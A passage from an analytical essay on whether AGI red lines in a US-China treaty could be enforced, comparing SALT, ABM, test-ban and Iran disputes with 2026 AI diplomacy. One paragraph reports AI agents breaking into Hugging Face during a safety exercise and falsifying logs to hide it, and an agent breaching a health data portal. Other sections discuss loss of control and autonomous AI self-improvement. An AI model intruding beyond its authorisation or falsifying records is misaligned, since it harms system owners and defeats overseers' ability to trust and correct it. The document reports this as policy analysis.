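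These results suggest that people can maintain restraint when they are slightly unsure where the danger begins, but not when they are very unsure. They are weak evidence about governments, because the players were students with small sums at stake, and each group played only once for money, so nobody could retaliate later. The players also had an advantage over governments, because the computer showed everyone exactly what the others had contributed.

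### Why a vague line is a different problem

The threshold in these experiments was uncertain until the wheel stopped, but it was never vague. Everyone could then see the number, and no player could dispute whether 140 chips met a threshold of 150. Players who gave too little lost automatically, so nobody had to be persuaded to punish them. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes an agreement to stay clear of a known threshold as one that "nature herself enforces".

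Unlike a climate threshold, an AGI threshold in a treaty has consequences only if the rival government enforces it. The rival has to decide that the threshold has been crossed and then punish the crossing, even though doing so also does it some harm, while the accused government disputes the decision. More research would reduce the uncertainty about a climate threshold, but it would not settle which definition of AGI the two governments had meant.

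AI may present both problems. There could be a point at which developers lose control of their systems, and nobody knows where it is. The experiments suggest that fear of reaching it would not be enough to make rivals hold back. A treaty could help by setting a known line well short of that point and punishing those who cross it, but not if the parties could also dispute where that line was.

### Can an ambiguous red line deter?

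A vague line might still hold back a cautious government that doesn't know how much its rival will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines on these grounds in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that much of the law relies on deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrains people.

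Both examples differ from an AGI treaty in important ways. A cyberattack that blacks out a country is an obvious event, whereas AI improves through many small steps. Courts decide what "reasonable" means in each case, and people generally accept their decisions. Although Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vague lines, they call AGI a "vacuous" threshold and say that a state threatening sabotage over it would not usefully shape its rival's expectations. Their view is telling because both helped write the 100-point definition of AGI.

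Whether an ambiguous line makes a government cautious depends on how wide the ambiguity is. Suppose a government gains 1 from each step forward in AI and would lose 50 if it crossed its rival's unknown line. If the line is equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps, the first step carries an expected loss of 5, so the government stays where it is. If the line could be at any of the next hundred steps, the expected loss is only 0.5, so the government goes ahead. It stops after about fifty steps, when only about fifty possible positions for the line remain and the expected loss from the next step has risen to match the gain. Definitions of AGI disagree by decades, so the second case looks closer to the truth.

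Researchers have more experience with lines of this kind from Iran's nuclear programme. Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, ask which weaknesses in each line a government can exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. Possible lines include enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. A test is unmistakable but comes too late to prevent the bomb, while enrichment comes much earlier but also produces fuel for power stations. A line for AI faces the same trade-off, because the early steps towards a dangerous system look like ordinary commercial research.

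Even close allies have drawn the line for Iran in different places. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's position, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, with Benjamin Netanyahu's, that it must not have the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's position treats enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as essentially equivalent to a bomb. Iran could therefore have crossed Netanyahu's line without crossing Obama's, much as Astra is AGI by one definition and not by another. Later American statements were vaguer. Brewer and Miller recount in *A Redline for Iran?* that Robert Malley, an envoy in the Biden administration, said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort".

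Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw the line. He thinks governments prefer tangible indicators and pay too little attention to the other side's goals. His point also applies to AI, since a rival might reasonably tolerate a system in a hospital but fear the same system in a weapons laboratory. But a government's goals are even harder to verify than what its AI systems can do.

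Vague language can also help the side making threats. Perkovich argues in *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty-first century* that the less precisely people talk about nuclear danger, the more fear a manipulative leader can create. A government looking for an excuse to leave an AGI treaty could benefit from vague language about AGI in the same way.

### Which AI project would justify sabotage?

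A state may not need to agree with its rival on a definition of AGI if it is willing to act on its own fears. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence strategy based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the project as an imminent threat to its survival, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Neither side would make a bid for superintelligence because each would expect the other to respond this way.

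Under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, the attack comes before the feared event. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb, but its denials did not protect the programme. This is evidence against the claim that a denial prevents a response, although attacking the data centres of a nuclear power like China would be far more dangerous.

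The strategy still needs some idea of what to sabotage. Its main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do fully autonomous research to build better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is the most plausible route both to dominance and to losing control. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene.

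Critics doubt that the line is clear enough. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike. They ask at what point China should act if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. Strategists call this kind of gradual advance salami slicing, because each slice is too thin to seem worth a war.

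*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, makes the same objection and adds that full automation is about the last point at which a rival could respond. It also finds the strategy circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. And sabotage might only slow a project down, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or at the concentration of computing power.

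The term "fully autonomous" is also imprecise. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a manager approves 500 changes with one click, a government could say that a human was in charge, and its rival could disagree.

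Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line fixed in advance. States can talk continually about which developments would alarm them, and if that fails, one can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the other has gone too far. They are probably right about how a determined government would behave, and their reply answers part of the denial argument. But each side would then be enforcing a limit based on its own judgement instead of one both had accepted, and the other side would learn where that limit was only after an attack.

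It also works only while each side can see and damage the other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers both conditions necessary for stability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

So the greater danger of a vague line may be that a country responds to a crossing that never happened, rather than that nobody responds to a real one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly thought its rival was close to a disarming attack might strike first. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period is the ambiguous one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure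 of each other's capabilities and thresholds. She would shorten it by developing AGI quickly and with some openness. If she is right, a treaty that stopped both countries just short of AGI would keep them in that period for as long as the treaty lasted.

### Would anyone believe the denial?

Intelligence services could ignore the label and assess what a system can do. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, recommends something similar for the United States. He argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own is a threat whether or not an American system is better, so analysts should measure its absolute abilities rather than how it compares with American systems. A government could then list the abilities it feared, watch for them, and respond when they appeared, whatever its rival called the system.

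Its judgement would depend on the quality of its information. Remler reports that by June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published just three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models' release. The technical work was already complete, so officials may have known more than they published. But the developers had released these systems, and a secret one would be much harder to assess.

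Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of how intelligence services can misjudge a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Analysts who counted chips and data centres would have missed the improvements in algorithms that made R1 possible. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and takes it for a push towards superintelligence. He expects governments to make these errors more likely by spreading false information that understates their progress.

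A government's own companies might contradict its claim that the line is uncrossed, because developers gain customers and investors by saying that AGI has arrived. If a treaty had been in force in September 2026, when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said this, American diplomats would have struggled to tell China that no American company had built AGI.

Such remarks are an obstacle to denial, but probably a temporary one. The diplomats could have dismissed them as salesmanship. Companies would also become more careful about what they said if announcing AGI meant having to shut down the product. And a military laboratory has no commercial reason to advertise its work, so the most worrying system might never be announced.

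The boasting would give China more statements to quote against the United States than the United States would have against China. Arnold notes that the major American laboratories openly name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while China's leading ones describe their ambitions in terms of the national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. China could quote the American statements whether it sincerely believed that the line had been crossed or only wanted a reason to leave the treaty.

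## How have arms treaties with undefined key terms fared?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union more than once signed an arms agreement without settling what its key term meant. Their disputes over these terms are some of the best evidence on whether a government would use a vague definition to deny that it had crossed an agreed threshold.

### What counted as a "heavy" missile?

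In May 1972 the two countries signed the Interim Agreement, one of two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of land-based launchers, mostly underground silos, for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Article II also banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. According to Aerospace Corporation (2021), the ban was meant to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, its largest. Bigger missiles could carry more destructive power, and the Americans feared that enough of them could destroy US missiles in their silos.

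The text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) defines neither "light" nor "heavy". According to a Defense Department paper that Connor (1976) circulated in *SALT Compliance*, the Americans wanted a definition, but the Soviet side rejected every proposal that contained a number.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had seemed more flexible. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that week's Moscow summit shows him telling President Nixon that the word "insignificant" was "very vague" and that a percentage might be better. The two leaders provisionally agreed that neither silos nor missiles should grow significantly. Brezhnev objected to Nixon's idea of a separate American statement, asking, "What kind of an agreement would it be if it leads to interpretations?"

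By 25 May, the day before the signing, the formula under discussion covered only silos. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked for a limit of 10–15 per cent. Leonid Smirnov, a Soviet deputy premier, asked what they would do about an increase of 15½ per cent. The Soviet side accepted the 10–15 per cent limit the next day, but only for silos.

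The Americans then made the kind of statement Brezhnev had objected to, saying they would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM in service. They had probably expected to need it, since Smith (1972), the chief American negotiator, had included a draft in a telegram three days before the signing. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed. The statement was also vague, because the two sides had defined "significantly" numerically for silos but not for missiles.

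### The SS-19

By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11, its main light ICBM, with a new missile, the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gives the SS-11's volume as 69 cubic metres and the SS-19's as about 100, an increase of about 45 per cent. Whether the SS-19 counted as heavy depended on which rule was applied.

| Rule | Was the SS-19 heavy? |
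|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, Article II | Unclear, because the agreement did not define "heavy" |
| Interim Agreement, limit on silo growth | Irrelevant, so long as the silo grew by no more than 10–15 per cent |
| American statement of May 1972 | Yes, because it was much larger than the SS-11 |
| American notice that the limit was 70 cubic metres, reported by Heritage Foundation | Yes, by about 30 cubic metres |
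| American position of early 1975 | No, but anything larger would be |
| SALT II, 1979 | No, but anything heavier would be |

The limit on silos was precise by comparison, but it did not stop the missiles from growing. It was also unclear whether a silo could grow by 15 per cent in only one dimension or in both. A silo's volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter, so making it 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to its volume, making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent (1.15² = 1.32), and doing both adds 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that the limit allowed the full increase in only one dimension. Even a silo of the same size could hold a bigger missile if compressed air pushed the missile out before its engines fired, because the missile then needed less empty space around it.

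The United States complained in early 1975 that the SS-19 was "significantly greater" than the SS-11. It did so in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum the two governments had set up for such disputes. It also said that any missile larger than the SS-19 must count as heavy, which in practice raised the American threshold to the size of the new missile. The Soviet side replied that the agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had resolved the matter in 1972. In April the two governments agreed to leave the issue to the negotiations on a second treaty.

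American officials conceded in a State Department report of July 1979, reprinted in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, that the SS-19's size was "not a violation". The Heritage Foundation, which was much more critical of Moscow, also thought the Soviets had violated an American idea of the agreement's spirit "but not its letter". *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a document from the CIA's files, cites published analyses that went further and accused the Soviets of deception in the negotiations of May 1972. Brezhnev's remarks about missile size lend this some support, but his delegation had openly rejected the American statement, so the Americans knew before they signed that the two sides had not agreed on a definition.

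The Soviet Union had therefore not breached the Interim Agreement. It deployed the missile openly and defended it as legal, and the United States had to agree. The agreement survived, but its ban on conversion had failed to stop the growth that worried the Americans.

### Repairing the word

The definition of a heavy missile was still on a list of unresolved issues attached to a November 1975 draft treaty, now held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The two sides settled it in SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which they signed in June 1979. Article II(7) defined an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight was greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM then deployed. A common understanding identified that missile as the SS-19.

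The drafters defined both quantities. Launch-weight was the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight was roughly the combined weight of the missile's warhead vehicles, the devices for releasing and aiming them, and its aids for getting past defences. The drafters treated an aiming device as another rocket stage, and excluded its weight from throw-weight, if it could add more than 1,000 metres per second to a warhead's speed.

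The definition of "heavy" used the SS-19 itself as the standard instead of a weight in tonnes, so the two governments could agree on the threshold without first agreeing on a figure. They also replaced the old silo rule with a 32 per cent limit on the increase in volume, which is the increase from making a silo 15 per cent wider and no deeper.

Both sides could have weighed missiles in 1972. By 1979, however, the Soviet Union had already built the SS-19, and a limit set just above it restricted Moscow much less than one set just above the SS-11 would have. The Americans got a clear definition by accepting the SS-19, which they had once called heavy, as a light missile. The same could happen with AI if each government refused to define AGI until its next system was sure to be permitted.

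Precise terms narrowed the arguments but did not end them. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM and counted a missile as new if, for example, its length, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 per cent. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25. Moscow replied that it was a permitted modernisation of the older SS-13. The dispute was over whether the missile's throw-weight had changed by more than 5 per cent, a narrower question than whether a missile was "heavy".

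SALT II never entered into force. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that President Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration of the treaty in January 1980. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reports that President Reagan decided to keep observing its terms after it was due to expire at the end of 1985, even as he accused the Soviet Union of nine violations of various arms treaties. He abandoned its limits in 1986. The idea of limiting throw-weight lasted longer, and the 1991 START treaty capped each side's total at 3,600 metric tons, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*.

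### Denying a breach and then stopping

Some disputes in the Commission went better. The companion Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles and banned testing ordinary air-defence radars "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which appeared to be testing "in an ABM mode" under the interpretation the United States had announced in 1972. When the United States complained, the Soviet Union denied testing any air-defence radar in this way and said the treaty allowed using radars to take measurements on test ranges, but the activity stopped soon afterwards.

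The Soviets had a similar complaint about American shelters. Both countries had promised not to use "deliberate concealment" that would hinder the other's satellites. In 1973 the United States began covering some of its silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet while it worked on them. Its earlier shelters had been 300 or 700 square feet. It said the shelters were only for keeping out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977, still insisting that it had done nothing wrong, and stopped using them in May 1979.

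So a government can deny a breach and still stop what it was doing. The Commission met in private, which allowed each side to give way without publicly admitting a breach. But neither had much to lose, because the United States could cover its silos with something smaller and the Soviet Union could track its missiles with another radar. A government that had just built a decisive AI system would find it much harder to give way.

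### What is a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers had considered exempting very small tests, and their preferred limits ranged from the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT to hundreds of tons. In August 1995 President Clinton backed a ban with no exemption. The American government has since maintained that all five recognised nuclear powers accepted this "zero yield" standard.

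Under the American interpretation of zero yield, the treaty bans any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. It allows subcritical experiments, although these also release a trace of nuclear energy. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes, so that one split leads to an average of kⁿ splits in the nth generation. If k is below 1, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. With k at 0.9, the average falls to about 0.005 splits by the 50th generation. If k is above 1, the reaction is supercritical and grows. With k at 1.1, the average reaches about 117 splits by the same generation.

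This is a clear line in physics, but outsiders have great difficulty telling which side of it an experiment falls on. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A test with a yield of a few kilograms can take place inside a steel chamber without producing a recognisable seismic signal. Setting off a larger explosion in a big underground cavity can reduce its signal by a factor of up to about 70.

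American officials have sometimes been too quick to suspect a nuclear test. In August 1997, some thought a seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site might be a test. Seismologists traced it to the floor of the Kara Sea, well away from the site, and the CIA's expert panel later agreed that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. The State Department went further in 2020, saying Russia had carried out experiments that produced a nuclear yield. It also expressed concern about China, but on weaker grounds, such as heavy activity at the Lop Nur test site and gaps in the data from Chinese monitoring stations. Both countries denied the accusations.

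The dispute grew sharper in October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later he told an interviewer that Russia and China were testing in secret. Both governments again denied it. Trump's energy secretary said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions, so it was unclear what Trump meant by "an equal basis."

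In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it, citing a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 recorded in Kazakhstan. China rejected the accusation. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that they were too weak for it to identify the cause from those data alone.

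A rough calculation shows how little such a signal proves. One common formula for explosions in hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. With perfect muffling, the same signal could come from a nuclear test of nearly 400 tonnes. It could also come from a mining blast or a small earthquake.

The missing definition did little to help Russia or China here. Both denied carrying out small supercritical tests, rather than arguing that such tests were legal, and the denials were hard to disprove because the tests are hard to detect. If better evidence appeared, however, the accused government could still argue that its experiment was not an "explosion". American critics have long worried that Russia or China interprets the word more loosely than the United States does.

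The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, countries have mostly refrained from testing, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Nobody has clarified the treaty's wording. Experts have proposed that countries visit one another's test sites with radiation detectors, which would help with detection, but the countries would still have to agree on how to interpret the results.

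### When a government reinterprets its own promise

The ABM Treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space. It described missile defences as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that other technologies, such as lasers, might one day do the same job, and agreed that the two sides would discuss specific limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if they appeared.

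For years the American government took this to mean that it could not develop or test space-based lasers for missile defence. In October 1985, two years after Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield, his administration declared that the treaty, whose text had not changed, allowed development and testing and required the other side's agreement only for deployment. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* calls this an "ill-conceived attempt" at reinterpretation.

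The most important resistance came from inside the United States. The administration promised to follow the stricter interpretation in practice but maintained that it did not have to. Senators objected that the government had described the treaty differently when seeking their approval in 1972, and Congress refused to fund tests that violated the stricter interpretation. The Clinton administration formally returned to that interpretation in 1993. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left under the withdrawal clause without any dispute over definitions.

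The Soviet Union exploited a different weakness in the same treaty. Early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, but radars for tracking objects in space were exempt. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. Because the exemption depended on a radar's purpose, the Soviets could deny the violation for about six years even though the United States could see the radar.

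### A date in place of a definition

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives nuclear-weapon states different obligations from other states, so it has to define them. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so, the last of them China in 1964.

This definition has caused very little argument about which states qualify. India, which was not a party to the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. That label made no difference under Article IX(3), because "other nuclear explosive device" covered peaceful explosions, and the test came more than seven years too late to make India a nuclear-weapon state. The drawback of such a precise rule is that it excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are all widely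 believed to have nuclear weapons.

The rule identifies the states that already had the bomb. The treaty forbids other states to "manufacture" one but does not define when manufacture begins. That term is closer to AGI, since a country can master many of the steps towards a bomb and still deny that it is making one. The clear definition of membership also did not prevent a dispute over leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

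### Why AGI is harder to define than a missile

Arms agreements with vague terms lasted for years, and suspected cheating did not always end them, so a deniable breach would not necessarily end an AGI treaty. But most of the suspected breaches offered only a modest advantage. The United States could tolerate the SS-19 while it negotiated a better definition. If AGI gave its owner a decisive lead, the other side might not have time to negotiate.

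The more important difference is that Moscow and Washington both knew "heavy" referred to a missile's size. By any of the measures they discussed, the SS-19 was bigger than the SS-11, and they disagreed over whether it was big enough to count as heavy. Different definitions of AGI can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as when one system is better at office work and the other at factory work. Two governments would have to agree on what to measure before they could argue about where to set the threshold.

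The SALT negotiators also argued over whether to measure silos or missiles, and volume or weight, but they could combine these quantities. SALT II classified a missile as heavy if it exceeded the SS-19 in either launch-weight or throw-weight, which usually rise together. Combining definitions of AGI in this way would not work. If a system counted as AGI when it met any serious definition, existing systems would already qualify, because the commentary in *Nature* classifies them as AGI. If it had to meet every definition, a government could build an extremely dangerous system and claim it was not AGI by pointing to some trivial task that it failed.

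The test ban rests on an even better boundary, because a chain reaction behaves quite differently when each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission than when it causes fewer. The nearest equivalent in AI might be the point at which each improvement a system makes to itself leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, but nobody knows how to measure this.

Finke thinks the conditions for loosening an AI agreement generally face a trade-off between being unambiguous and accurately reflecting the danger. The limit on silos had the same problem. Inspectors could check a silo's width from satellite photographs, but the Americans were worried about the missile inside. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a similar choice for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement between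 the United States and China sets its numerical limits in training compute, while AGI appears in their explanation of what those limits are meant to prevent.

Negotiators also had more time with missiles than they would have with AI. They took seven years to define "heavy", and the largest light missile grew by about half in that time. Even a test as hard as ARC-AGI-3 stayed beyond the ability of AI systems for only a few months.

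## What have the United States and China said about AGI, superintelligence and red lines?

The United States and China have begun official talks about AI but are not negotiating a limit on AGI. Their statements so far give some idea of how they would handle a disputed term. In September 2026 President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the three-day summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for handling incidents.

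Each government then published its own account. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
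|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Warning channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Respects" Trump's term, but writes "AI" |

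Both governments clearly mean the same meetings and channel, so the two names will not confuse attendees. But they described their agreement on terminology differently. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), Beijing said only that it respected the change and "attaches importance" to it, which does not commit China to using the term.

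Something similar had happened at the leaders' summit in Beijing in May, when they agreed on "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) argued in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments define the phrase differently, and called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity". Trump and Xi met again in November and, according to the Chinese account quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Ambiguity does little harm in a statement of goodwill, because neither side has to decide whether the other has broken it, but they would have to decide that under a limit on AGI.

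### When superintelligence means any AI

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Researchers had reserved "superintelligence" for systems far beyond the best humans, which most of them think nobody has built. The administration uses the word for AI in general, including the chatbots people already have on their phones, so it no longer marks a level of capability that a developer could reach by building a better system.

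The campaign against superintelligence is harder to follow because the administration uses the word for AI of any kind. In that sense, the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's statement called for would cover all AI. In November 2026 VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", and that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. They do disagree, since Ansari wants a pause as well as a ban, but the superintelligence she wants to ban is a kind of system that may not exist yet, while Trump was using the word for the whole industry.

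The VOA article switches between the two meanings. It applies "SI" to the ordinary AI that armies use to speed up decisions, then quotes Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans.

Treaty drafters could restore the older meaning of "superintelligence" by writing it into the text, but they would still have to deal with what officials had already said. Trump has called the United States "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", and China could quote that back at him if a treaty banned superintelligence. The renaming has not affected the term "AGI", which is a small point in favour of using it in a treaty. Neither government used the term "AGI" in describing the new dialogue.

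### A warning channel without a published trigger

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat those talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as a specialised way to manage security risks.

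Later that year, President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. At the May 2026 summit, the two sides agreed to start again. A Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

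By September it was much easier to argue for a channel. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to an October VOA report. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, asked how the United States or China would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

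Stan reports that just before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. They may have settled some of this in private.

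Outside experts have suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by logogram, would include the theft of a frontier model by a group that then lets it spread. If an American agent got into a Chinese hospital's computers and read some patient records without damaging anything, Triolo's trigger would require a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not.

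None of these triggers depends on whether the system is AGI. A fairly limited agent could set off any of them, and being AGI would not be enough to set one off. Vagueness also does less harm here than it would in a ban, because a government that is unsure whether something counts as an incident can call anyway, and the worst result is usually an awkward conversation.

A government might still prefer to keep quiet about an accident, because reporting it would reveal something about its systems and their weaknesses to a rival. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. He also thought each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, so that it learned of them, before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* lists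 shared definitions of AI risks and incidents first among the four functions it proposes for such a forum.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November, a little over a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Sharing these testing methods could eventually help with setting a capability limit, since each government would at least know how the other measures a system. But Bessent proposed no limit, and ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

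The leaders met on 19 November. The next day Bessent described what he considered one of the main achievements of the trip, an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. He put it in three ways in one interview, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
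- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These wordings would permit different things. A ship's defence system that automatically fires at incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time, would break a rule requiring humans to take part in "any" military decision. It might be legal under a rule about "major" actions, depending on how "major" is defined. The third version covers only the launch of an operation, so a commander could start a campaign and leave every later choice of target to software.

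Bessent was speaking on television and may not have intended three separate rules. VOA reports that the two governments did not include the agreement in any written statement after the talks, so there is no agreed text to check his wording against. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a much broader remark by Xi that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

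Jiang Tianjiao, who studies international security at Fudan University in Shanghai, has warned that in this kind of agreement, two governments can accept the same words, such as "meaningful human control", and use them to justify different practices. For example, one air force might require an officer to approve each target, while another required approval only for the mission. Both could truthfully say that they had kept a human in control as they understood it. The denial problem arises here too, even though the two sides agree on the principle.

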